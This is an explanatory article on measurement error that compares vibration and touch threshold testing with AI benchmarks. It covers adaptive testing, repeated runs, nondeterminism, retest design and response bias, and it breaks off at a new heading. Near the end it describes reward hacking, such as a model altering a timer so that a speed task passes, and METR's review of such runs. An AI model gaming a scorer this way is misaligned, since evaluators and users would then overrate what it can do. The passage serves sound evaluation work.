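A plain staircase requires none of this mathematics, but the tester must be able to set the difficulty of each item. An examiner who wants a vibration 2 dB weaker turns a dial, and can present the same vibration again ten trials later. An AI benchmark has only a stock of different tasks, so the tester has to pick one close to the wanted difficulty.

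Two tasks at the same level can also require different knowledge. A model might pass a two-hour programming task and then fail an easier one because it involves an obscure file format. A staircase would record a reversal near the threshold, although the model might pass most other tasks at that level. Errors in the difficulty scale make this worse. Human working times are so imprecise that a staircase meant to double the task length after each success could easily move to a task that is actually shorter.

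IRT can work even when the available items are unevenly spread in difficulty, because each item has its own difficulty and discrimination. If the nearest available item is too easy, the computer gives less weight to a success on it. A staircase should still work on artificial tasks whose difficulty can be set directly, such as Kutomanov's lists of replacement rules.

### Adaptive tests on AI benchmarks

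In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to follow six language models through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each model on six benchmarks, with 10 to 500 items per benchmark. They had already estimated the items' difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 other models. After each answer, the computer chose the item with the highest Fisher information at the model's estimated ability.

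With 100 items per benchmark, a model's rank on one benchmark differed from its rank on a related one by 8.7 places on average, compared with 16.9 places when the researchers used random items and counted correct answers. Most of this improvement came from the scoring, since scoring random items with IRT reduced the difference to 10.6 places.

Choosing items adaptively mainly made the results less noisy. The researchers measured noise by adding up all the rises and falls in a model's score during training and dividing the total by its overall gain, so a score that only rose would get about 1. The ratio was 6.1 with adaptive items, 17.8 with random items scored by IRT, and 30.5 with a fixed subset of 100 items other researchers had selected. Another fixed subset, averaging 143 items per benchmark, predicted ranks as well as an adaptive test of the same length but was three times as noisy.

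The adaptive tests also avoided faulty items. A random selection of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive selection. A question with a wrong answer key doesn't separate strong models from weak ones, so its discrimination is low and the computer rarely chooses it.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested finished models and used far more calibration data, from at least 3,467 models per benchmark. Its system, ATLAS, aims for a standard error of 0.1 and stops after 30 to 500 items. The table compares ATLAS's ability estimates with those from the full item bank. The fixed subset in the table is the most accurate of the three fixed subsets tested on each benchmark.

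| Benchmark | ATLAS: items | ATLAS: average error | Best fixed subset: items | Best fixed subset: average error | 100 random items: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 97 | 0.198 | 0.240 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 136 | 0.072 | 0.103 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 133 | 0.152 | 0.167 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 249 | 0.096 | 0.150 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 100 | 0.134 | 0.183 |

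ATLAS clearly beat the fixed subsets on HellaSwag and ARC. On WinoGrande it reached nearly the same error with about half as many items. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it was no more accurate than 100 random items, though it used 30 fewer.

Its stopping rule also seems to underestimate the error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 0.1, the average absolute error should be about 0.08, but on three of the five benchmarks it was nearly twice that. This may be because selecting the most informative items favours items whose discrimination was overestimated during calibration. Some of the difference may also come from the full-bank estimates, which Li and colleagues calculated with a different statistical method.

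ATLAS was less successful at predicting the ordinary percentage score. On GSM8K its predictions were off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 2.6 for 100 random items and 2.0 for the best fixed subset. The items that reveal most about a model's ability aren't a representative sample of the benchmark, so ATLAS has to predict the results on all the others. Someone who only needs the percentage may do better with a representative subset.

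### Comparisons with a well-chosen fixed subset

A fixed subset is much simpler to use, so adaptive testing has to be noticeably better to be worth the trouble. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, compared the two on six benchmarks that test, for example, whether models refuse harmful requests. They repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and checked how well a small number of items reproduced the ten models' ranking on the full benchmark. They measured this by rank correlation, where 1 means the order was identical.

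| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Best fixed subset | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

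The adaptive method beat the fixed subsets on two benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. The comparison slightly favours the fixed subsets, because the table shows the best of five ways to select a subset and a tester wouldn't know in advance which would do best. Even so, these results give little reason to choose a different set of items for every model.

The adaptive method failed most clearly on SafetyBench. Random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000. Poor calibration probably contributed. Only 29 models had SafetyBench results, and the researchers set aside ten of them, leaving 19 from which to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of more than 11,000 items.

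Spagliardi and colleagues report savings of 80% to 99.9% for adaptive testing on benchmarks where it reached a correlation of 0.90. That is a fairly low standard for comparing similar models, since a ranking of ten models with all five neighbouring pairs swapped would still have a correlation of 0.94 with the original. Six items may be enough to tell safe models from unsafe ones, but they can't reliably rank similar models.

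A company that repeatedly tests one product has a different problem, because each version differs only slightly from the last. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an AI agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The researchers calibrated the questions on 287 runs, then tried to predict the score of each of the next 287 runs from part of that run.

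With 100 questions, an adaptive test that assumed a single ability was off by 2.92 percentage points on average. Random questions did about as well (2.94), and a fixed subset spread evenly over the range of difficulty did better (2.65). With 50 questions, the adaptive test was off by 6.46 points and the fixed subset by 3.28. With 200, the adaptive test was slightly more accurate than the fixed subset (1.37 points against 1.40).

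A version that allowed for several abilities did much better, with an error of 1.97 points with 100 questions and 1.03 with 200. Changes to an agent's tools can improve its results on some questions and not others, which a model with a single ability can't represent. On this evidence, the choice of statistical model matters at least as much as whether the test is adaptive.

She and Lin nevertheless put the fixed subsets into use, because their system runs many questions in parallel and developers want to see which questions start failing after a change. The fixed subset also worked on five other families of agents without new calibration. With 200 questions, its average error on those agents was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random questions.

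### What adaptive testing costs

The savings on each test do not include the answers needed for calibration. On HellaSwag, Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS with the answers of 3,467 models to 5,600 items, about 19 million in all. ATLAS saves about 5,560 answers for each new model, so if they had collected the calibration answers themselves, they would have had to test about 3,500 more models to save as many. They were able to take the answers from a public leaderboard, but a new benchmark of long and expensive tasks has no such archive.

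Calibration also becomes outdated. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC only on models released before May 2024 and tested the calibration on later ones, the average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from those in the calibration data.

An adaptive test can also take longer even though it uses fewer items, because each answer is needed to choose the next item. Suppose every task takes an agent ten minutes. With enough computers, a tester could run 200 fixed tasks at once and finish in ten minutes, but 100 adaptive tasks in sequence would take nearly 17 hours. Choosing ten at a time would cut this to 100 minutes, though the tasks within each batch would be less well matched to the agent.

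Different models also get different items. With ATLAS, two models' tests typically shared only 11% to 23% of their items. This gives up much of the advantage of comparing models question by question, and any error in the estimated difficulties can then favour one model over another. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping a complete record of each test's path, since nobody can reproduce the result without it.

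### When the bank has no hard items

No selection rule can find an informative item if the bank doesn't contain one. Suppose a model passes even the hardest items 95% of the time, and each item has a discrimination of 1. After 500 items, the most that ATLAS allows, the standard error would still be 0.21 logits. Reaching 0.1 logits would take more than 2,100 items.

IRT can make a saturated benchmark look more informative than it is. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues take this as evidence that IRT can still separate them. But if all 1,000 items were alike and had a discrimination of 1, failing one item instead of two would raise a model's estimated ability by 0.7 logits. A difference of one failure could easily disappear if the models were tested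 again, so the wide range of abilities doesn't mean that the benchmark can reliably rank the safest models.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that items too hard for every calibration model all get the same maximum difficulty, because the data contain nothing to tell them apart. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones will soon reach these items, and the computer will have no basis for choosing among them. The researchers recommend recalibrating regularly with new models. But recalibration can separate the hardest items by difficulty only if it includes models that sometimes pass them, and a new leading model may be the only one that does.

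## What repeating a trial means for a person and for a model

Choosing trials well reduces measurement error, and so does repeating them, but repetition helps much more with a vibration than with an AI task. A second burst at 105 dB is a fresh test of the same sensation, while running the same programming task again mostly shows whether the model can do that task and reveals little about other tasks of the same length.

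### Repeating a vibration

Near a person's threshold, the answer to a burst depends mostly on momentary noise, and the burst contains nothing to memorise. An examiner can therefore treat 20 answers to bursts of the same strength as nearly independent, like 20 tosses of one coin. If the person has a 50% chance of feeling each burst, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 11 percentage points. Using 80 bursts would halve that error.

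This works only if each answer depends solely on the strength of the current burst and the person's success curve. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* (Rouder and Mehrvarz, 2026) calls this a strong assumption, and experiments on touch show that it fails in several ways.

The skin adapts to vibration. In *An Adaptation-Induced Repulsion Illusion in Tactile Spatial Perception*, researchers vibrated a spot on the arm and measured its threshold with monofilaments. The threshold was 0.16 grams without vibration and 0.20 grams after 40 seconds of it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers also vibrated the spot for seven seconds before every trial, the threshold rose to 0.80 grams.

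Thresholds can also drift during a session. In *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts*, Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg (2015) applied weak electrical pulses to volunteers' forearms for ten minutes. One volunteer's threshold rose from 0.09 to 0.95 milliamps. An ordinary fit, which assumes a constant threshold, gave a fair average of 0.56 milliamps. But the fitted curve was only about a tenth as steep as the one the researchers got by tracking the threshold over time, so a fairly consistent person looked erratic. They chose this volunteer because of the drift, so the example doesn't show how common such large changes are.

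Attention and earlier answers also affect how people respond. *Rhythmic Fluctuations in Tactile Attention* found that the share of faint touches people notice rises and falls rhythmically. In a two-choice sensory task, *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* found that people favoured whichever answer had been correct on previous trials. The previous response explained only 3.3% of the variability in their answers, though some of the effects built up over many trials.

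### What correlated trials are worth

When answers depend on one another, a set of trials contains less information than the same number of independent trials. In *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011) simulated people who learned or whose performance fluctuated during a test. The usual confidence intervals were too narrow, and adding trials did not fix them.

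The size of the loss depends on ρ, the correlation between any two answers in the same group of trials:

effective number of trials = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, all n trials count in full. If ρ is 1, every answer repeats the first, so the group counts as one trial. For values in between, the effective number of trials stays below 1/ρ, however many trials the examiner adds.

*Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) uses a statistical model that leads to this formula. In the model, a person's chance of success at a given strength varies at random from one block of trials to the next. Schütt and colleagues simulated a moderate case, equivalent to a ρ of 0.04, where a block of 25 trials is worth about 13 independent trials, and a strong case, equivalent to a ρ of 0.25, where it is worth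 fewer than four. They had few data on which values are typical of real people.

Rouder and Mehrvarz report a more reassuring result. In one of their simulations, each person's threshold varied from trial to trial as much as thresholds differed between people, and this barely changed the uncertainty of the results. But trial-to-trial variation mostly averages out, unlike the session-long errors that probably limited Gerr and Letz's results.

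### Repeating a task

For an AI model, the correlated trials are the runs on one task. GPT-5's estimated horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs would all have had the same result on only 3% of the tasks.

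Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data for 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the system either always succeeded or always failed. If runs were independent and success rates depended only on task length, the figure would have been about 60%. Even 60% is high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given system.

A model's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks therefore means something different from a person's 50% chance of feeling a vibration. Most of the uncertainty for the model is about which two-hour task it gets, not how a particular run will go. All runs on a task share whatever makes it harder or easier than its length suggests.

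With six runs per task and an illustrative ρ of 0.6, the effective number of runs is 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6), or 1.5. Six runs of one task therefore give as much information about the model's success rate at that length as single runs of 1.5 different tasks. Unlimited runs of the same task would raise the effective number to only 1.7.

Nguyen and Fithian include a correlation between runs in their fullest model, using the same statistical approach as Schütt and colleagues, but they don't report its fitted value. That value would be lower than the ρ needed here, because it covers only the agreement that remains after allowing for each task's difficulty. METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate. If the chance of success varies between tasks as Schütt and colleagues assume it varies between blocks, a ρ of about 0.7 would make all six runs agree on two thirds of the tasks. Six runs would then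 provide as much information as 1.3 independent runs.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation directly by running most of their systems 64 times on each question. One of their tests was GAIA, whose questions often require web searches and other tools. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.77 on the two easier levels and 0.63 on the hardest. For the older GPT-4o, it was 0.56 to 0.66 on the easier levels and 0.30 on the hardest. Some of the variation between runs may have come from the scoring rather than the models being tested, since an AI model marked the answers and runs longer than two minutes counted as failures.

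This correlation is an ICC that compares questions, whereas the ICCs in touch testing compare people. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses an ICC to compare configurations of AI agents. It warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks would count differences between tasks as differences between configurations, inflating the result.

As in touch testing, a low ICC doesn't necessarily mean a large error. Mustahsan and colleagues call GPT-4o's single-run results on the hardest level essentially unreliable, because randomness between runs accounted for 70% of the variance. But GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of those questions correctly, so the total variance was small. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly and had a higher ICC, yet their figures imply that this randomness gives its score on one run of the level's 26 questions a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 4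 for GPT-4o.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

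Even when a model is set to always choose the most probable token, it often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore lead to slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

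Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculation, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the original software. Only someone who controls the server can change the software in this way, and a tester using a company's model over the internet usually doesn't control it.

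*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such rounding differences noticeably affect tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affect those near 0 or 1. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0, so *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, had to leave the setting out for them.

Small differences can grow when a model works as an agent, because one changed command leads to a different result, which the model must then respond to. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared pairs of identical runs on web development tasks at temperature 0. With one model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail, and with another, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did. On one small project the pass rate fell from 60% to 25%. The effect on the score for a whole benchmark is much smaller, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

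*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation in their scores and sometimes increased it. For one agent based on Qwen3-32B, the variation rose from 0.7% to 1.2%.

Even when a low temperature makes a score more repeatable, it may not improve the measurement. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At 0.8 most of the error came from differences between runs, and at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions, but the total was about the same. A likely reason is that a model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly at a high temperature may do so almost every time at a low one, so scores vary less between runs but more between questions. Changing the temperature can also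 change the average score, so it is usually better to average several runs at the model's normal setting.

### Resetting, copying and freezing a model

Practice and fatigue shouldn't affect an AI model, provided the tester clears its memory and any files it left behind between trials. Wang points out that this makes it possible to measure the randomness in a model's answers directly, unlike a person's, because people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts.

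Testers can also run many copies at once. METR starts six separate runs for each task, about 1,000 in all, which in theory takes about a day. In practice a full evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, because software breaks and people have to check suspicious results. Copies that run at the same time may also share a problem. If a website the agents need is slow for an hour, many runs may fail together, much as a cold room can affect a patient's whole session. Spreading the runs over several days is therefore safer.

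A model can stay exactly the same for years if someone keeps a copy of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This applies most clearly to open-weight models. A company that hosts a model can change the model, its hidden instructions or the software around it without telling users or changing the model's name. Even saved weights can behave differently on different servers. When METR tests open models, it looks for a host with "stable, correct inference".

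### A retest study for a model

A good retest study would separate the randomness between runs from changes between sessions and from the choice of tasks. One design needs a large pool of tasks and a frozen version of the model:

1. Draw two sets of 200 tasks, A and B, at random from the pool.
2. Fix the prompt, the scaffold, the temperature and the limits on tokens and time.
3. Run set A six times in the first week, starting every run with a clean memory.
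4. Run sets A and B six times each a few weeks later.

Differences between runs in the same week show how much the model's results vary at random. Differences between the two tests on set A show whether anything changed between sessions. Differences between sets A and B in the later session show how much the choice of tasks matters.

In a hypothetical example, a model has an average success rate of 50%, and its chance of success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, as it would if the chance were 90% on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half. A single pass-or-fail result has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differences between tasks account for 0.4² = 0.16 of this, and differences between runs account for the remaining 0.09. The correlation between two runs of the same task is therefore 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, close to the values Mustahsan and colleagues measured.

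If both tests use the same tasks, only the differences between runs count as error:

standard error = √(0.09/(200 × runs per task))

If each test uses freshly drawn tasks, the differences between tasks count as well:

standard error = √(0.16/200 + 0.09/(200 × runs per task))

The smallest detectable change is 2.77 times the standard error, as in touch testing.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error | Smallest detectable change |
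|---|---|---|---|
| Same 200 tasks in both tests | 1 | 2.1 points | 5.9 points |
| Same 200 tasks in both tests | 6 | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 200 new tasks in each test | 1 | 3.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 200 new tasks in each test | 6 | 3.0 points | 8.2 points |

Retesting a model on the same tasks shows whether its performance on those tasks has changed. If a hosted model scored 4 points lower on set A in the second test, six runs per task would be enough to show that the drop was probably real, but one run per task would not. The cause could be the model, the server or the tester's own software. This design also suits a company that wants an AI system to do a fixed list of jobs, since the company doesn't need to know how well the system would do on others.

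Testing on new tasks measures how well the model does on tasks of this kind. For this purpose, running each task six times is barely better than running it once. Even unlimited runs of the same tasks would leave a standard error of 2.8 points and a smallest detectable change of 7.8. If the tester spread the same 1,200 runs over 1,200 different tasks, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the smallest detectable change 4.0.

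Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend spending a fixed budget on more tasks rather than more runs of each task. In their example of 400 runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks 40 times each. The example assumes that results vary much more between tasks than between runs of the same task, but even with the lowest correlation they measured on GAIA, 0.30, the reduction would be 61%. They also give a simpler formula that treats every run as independent. For 200 tasks run six times each, it would give a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too large for estimating performance on those same tasks and less than half the correct figure for estimating performance on new ones.

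Before choosing a design, a tester can estimate the variance between runs by running the benchmark twice and halving the share of tasks that change between pass and fail. In the invented example, 18% of the tasks would change, which gives a variance of 0.09. In *WatchPoint*, 11.5% changed for the first model, which implies a variance of about 0.06, so that model was somewhat more consistent than the invented one.

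More runs are much more useful for comparing two similar models on the same tasks. Pairing the results by task cancels much of the variation between tasks, but not the randomness between runs, because each model's runs are separate. Wang found that this randomness is usually the larger source of error here. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be detectable if each model gets separate questions. Giving both models the same questions lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

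Small gains still take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) statistically analyzed repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, while a 1-point gain takes about 36. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so 36 runs means 18,000 attempts. Those attempts would establish the gain only on those 500 tasks, and the new model could be no better on others if its strengths differ from the old model's.

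## When answers reflect something other than ability

Repeating a test shows how much its results vary by chance, but not whether they reflect the ability the tester wanted to measure. A patient who says "yes" only when completely certain will get a high vibration threshold each time, even with healthy nerves. Results can also be consistently wrong because people use a cue the tester overlooked, or because they aren't trying. Test results for AI models can be misleading in similar ways.

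### Cautious and bold answers

Near the threshold, a person has to decide whether a vague sensation counts as a vibration. The amount of evidence they need before saying "yes" is their response criterion. Signal detection theory separates this criterion from sensitivity by using two rates. The hit rate is the share of real stimuli that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of blank trials on which they report a stimulus. Sensitivity, written d′, is:

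d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so it is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. Someone who feels nothing says "yes" equally often with and without a vibration, which gives a d′ of 0.

Suppose two people both have a d′ of 1.5 for the same faint vibration. The cautious one gives false alarms on 2% of blank trials and the bold one on 20%. By the formula, the cautious person reports the vibration 29% of the time and the bold one 74%. If d′ rises in proportion to amplitude, the cautious person's 50% threshold is 2.4 times as high, a difference of nearly 8 dB. At ISO's rate of normal ageing, that would make the cautious person's finger look more than 20 years older than the bold person's, although both are equally sensitive.

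The silent tuning fork in the IWGDF's test and the five blank trials in Dyck's algorithm are meant to catch people who say "yes" too readily. Five blank trials are too few to do this dependably, since the bold person in the example would have no false alarms about a third of the time. These checks also don't reveal caution, because a cautious person answers nearly all blank trials correctly. To correct for caution, the examiner has to use the blank trials when calculating the threshold.

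Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, did this with a test of vision. People saw a checkerboard for a twentieth of a second and reported whether it contained grey circles. The staircase ran in blocks of ten trials, five with circles and five without. After each block, the computer averaged the hit rate and the share of blank trials correctly called blank. It lowered the contrast if this average was above 70% and raised it if the average was below, with larger steps when the average was far from 70%. The threshold was the average contrast of the last three blocks.

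The researchers then showed each person 100 new trials at their estimated threshold, half of them blank. Among the 69 people in the analysis, average accuracy was 71% at the threshold from the new staircase and 84% at the threshold from a classic staircase that ignored false alarms. In a separate group of 25, accuracy was still 79.5% with a classic staircase run in the same kind of blocks, so the blocks did not explain the difference.

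Tarasi and colleagues conclude that classic methods overestimate thresholds, but much of the gap comes from a difference in targets. The classic staircase is designed to find the level at which people detect 70% of the circles, whereas the accuracy target was 70% across circles and blanks together. In the new trials at the classic threshold, people gave false alarms on 8% of the blanks. Someone with that false-alarm rate who detects 70% of the circles has an average accuracy of 81%, so even a perfect classic staircase would have overshot the accuracy target by 11 points.

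The new staircase also doesn't fully remove the effect of caution, although the researchers call it bias-free. The table shows the d′ that people with different false-alarm rates need to reach each target.

| False-alarm rate | d′ needed for a 70% hit rate | d′ needed for 70% average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.17 | 1.52 |
| 10% | 1.81 | 1.28 |
| 30% | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The most cautious of these people needs about twice the d′ of the boldest with the classic target, and about 1.4 times as much with the new one. This improvement takes little extra work, but two equally sensitive people can still get different thresholds.

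The new staircase had an ICC of 0.79 when 25 people took it twice. But their scores varied a lot, and the published figures imply a smallest detectable change of about 16 points of contrast, or 45% of the average threshold. Correcting for bias therefore doesn't make a test precise enough to track change in one person.

Forced choice avoids the problem more completely, because a person who has to say which of two posts is vibrating doesn't need to decide whether the sensation is strong enough to count. This is probably part of why Gerr and Letz found lower thresholds with forced choice than with the method of limits.

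### Models that guess and models that decline

A multiple-choice question works like a forced-choice trial if the model has to answer it. If the model can decline, its score also depends on how sure it has to be before it answers.

Two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and do no better than chance on the other 40. If one model guesses on those 40, it scores about 70, while a model that declines to answer them scores 60. A common correction deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer. The guessing model then loses about 10 points for its roughly 30 wrong answers, which brings its score to about 60 as well.

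The correction works less well when models have partial knowledge. A model with a 40% chance of getting a question right still gains 0.2 points on average by answering, so a cautious model that declines such questions gets a score that understates its knowledge. Requiring an answer to every question solves this, for the same reason that forced choice does in touch testing.

But people who use a model also need to know whether it will decline questions it can't answer, and a test that requires an answer to every question cannot measure this. A separate test could adapt the idea of blank trials by including some questions that have no correct answer, such as one asking for the boiling point of an invented compound. The share of these that the model answers anyway is its false-alarm rate. With 100 such questions, a rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

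Writing a convincing blank question is harder than running a blank trial in a touch test. A blank touch trial differs from a real one only in that the probe doesn't move, but an unanswerable question has different wording, which may reveal that something is wrong with it. If it does, the false-alarm rate applies only to unanswerable questions that are equally easy to spot.

### The two-point test

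Forced choice doesn't help if people can choose correctly for the wrong reason. The best-known example in touch is the two-point test, which dates from 1834. The examiner touches the skin with either one or two points and looks for the smallest separation at which the person can tell that there are two. This is supposed to measure how finely the skin resolves space, because two points within the area served by a single nerve fibre should feel like one.

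Craig and Johnson (2000), in *The Two-Point Threshold*, list several problems with the test. One is again the response criterion, because people differ in what they are willing to call "two". *A quantitative method for determining spatial discriminative capacity* describes sensations intermediate between one point and two, and cites a study in which thresholds at the same place on the body differed nearly fourfold between people. The other serious problem Craig and Johnson list is that people can tell two points from one at separations well below their two-point threshold.

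People may tell two points from one by noticing how strong the touch feels. According to Tong, Mao and Goldreich (2013), in *Two-Point Orientation Discrimination Versus the Traditional Two-Point Test for Tactile Spatial Acuity*, when one point presses on the centre of the skin area a nerve fibre responds to, adding a second point 1 mm away reduces the fibre's response by about 30% on average. A person could therefore pick out the two-point touch because it feels weaker, without feeling two separate points. At separations of about a centimetre the cue reverses, because two points activate about twice as many fibres as one.

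Tong and colleagues compared the test with a version designed to remove this cue. In that version, they touched the skin twice, both times with two points, once along the arm and once across it, and asked which direction came first. Both touches should produce the same total response on average, so people have to feel how the points are arranged. The examiner used ordinary digital calipers for both tests. A box hid the arm from view, and noise from a loudspeaker masked the sound of adjusting the calipers.

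Twenty-four healthy adults took both tests, with 50 trials of each on the fingertip, the base of the finger, the palm and the forearm. The researchers excluded five people whose answers on at least one test looked like pure guessing. When the caliper tips were closed, spatial resolution could not help, so people should have been right half the time. On these trials, the average success rate was significantly above 50% in all four places in the two-point test, but did not differ significantly from 50% anywhere in the orientation test. One person got 21 of 25 such trials right in the two-point test and 6 of 13 in the orientation test.

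On the two-point test, many people did so well at zero separation that they had no 75% threshold to measure. Only 5 of the 19 had one in all four places, compared with 15 on the orientation test. The tests agreed much better at wide separations, where their 95% thresholds were similar and both correlated closely with the spacing of touch receptors, at about 0.91. One way to correct for a flaw like this is therefore to choose a success rate higher than the cue alone can produce. However, this makes the test less reliable, because 95% thresholds varied more between retests than 75% thresholds did in the researchers' simulations.

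Not everyone accepts that the cue is intensity. *Tactile Acuity Charts* says the argument is relevant to nerves in the skin, but recent studies of the cortex found little evidence of a difference in the size of the response. Tong and colleagues considered two other cues. The tips might land at different times, but people need a delay of about 10 milliseconds to notice, and an earlier study found about 80% accuracy at zero separation with a machine that kept the delay below 2 milliseconds. Two closed tips are also longer than one, but only by 0.25 mm, and people need a difference of about 0.8 mm to notice it on the fingertip. Intensity remains the most likely explanation. Whatever the cue is, the results at zero separation show that the two-point test measures something besides spatial resolution.

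In patients, such a cue can hide nerve damage. Tong and colleagues cite a study in which the two-point test detected only 28% of mild cases of polyneuropathy. They also cite a study of patients with a nerve injured by jaw surgery, whose two-point results on the lip returned to normal much earlier than their results on a stricter test of spatial resolution. A surgeon relying on the two-point test would have thought the nerve had recovered before it had.

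Using forced choice to control for the response criterion can increase the effect of the intensity cue. In the forced-choice version, people feel one point and two points in quick succession, which makes a difference in intensity easy to notice. In an older version, the examiner touches the skin once per trial and tells people to say "two" only if they clearly feel two points. Tong and colleagues think this may reduce the effect of the cue, but answers then depend again on each person's response criterion. The orientation test is better because it removes the cue from the stimulus and can still use forced choice.

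### Shortcuts and runs that satisfy the scorer

An AI benchmark has a shortcut if a model can find the answer without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, the writer of a multiple-choice test may make the correct options longer than the wrong ones. A model that has learned to favor longer options will benefit in every run, so its score will be repeatable.

The trials with closed calipers suggest a check that also suits AI tests. The tester removes what the ability needs to work on and sees whether success falls to chance. In a reading test, the tester asks the questions without the passage. If a model still gets clearly more than the 25% expected by chance on 200 four-option questions, say more than 31%, it is using something else, such as general knowledge, a pattern in the options or a memory of the answers. The check doesn't show which. The tester then has to rewrite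 the items so that the shortcut no longer helps, as the orientation test did for touch. A score near chance doesn't rule out cues in the passage itself.

Longer tasks have another weakness. The model can act on its surroundings, so it may satisfy the scorer without doing the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking. A model asked to make a program faster, for instance, might alter the timer instead. The scorer would record a pass, and running the task again may well produce another pass.

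METR checks for this before it calculates a time horizon. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. This is slower than automatic scoring, and any run that isn't flagged keeps its pass. The work will also grow as tasks get longer, since a reviewer may have to follow many more steps to see what the model did.

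Testers also have to decide how to score reward hacks. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of the same length, completes eight properly, passes four by exploiting the scorer and fails eight. Its success rate is 60% if the exploits count as passes, 40% if they count as failures and 50% if they are left out. The length of these tasks could therefore be below, above or exactly at the model's 50% horizon. Counting exploits as failures makes sense for someone who needs the work done. But those failures are weaker evidence about ability, since the model might have completed the tasks if the exploit had not been available. Closing the loophole and rerunning the tasks would test this better than any scoring rule.

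### Feigned loss of feeling

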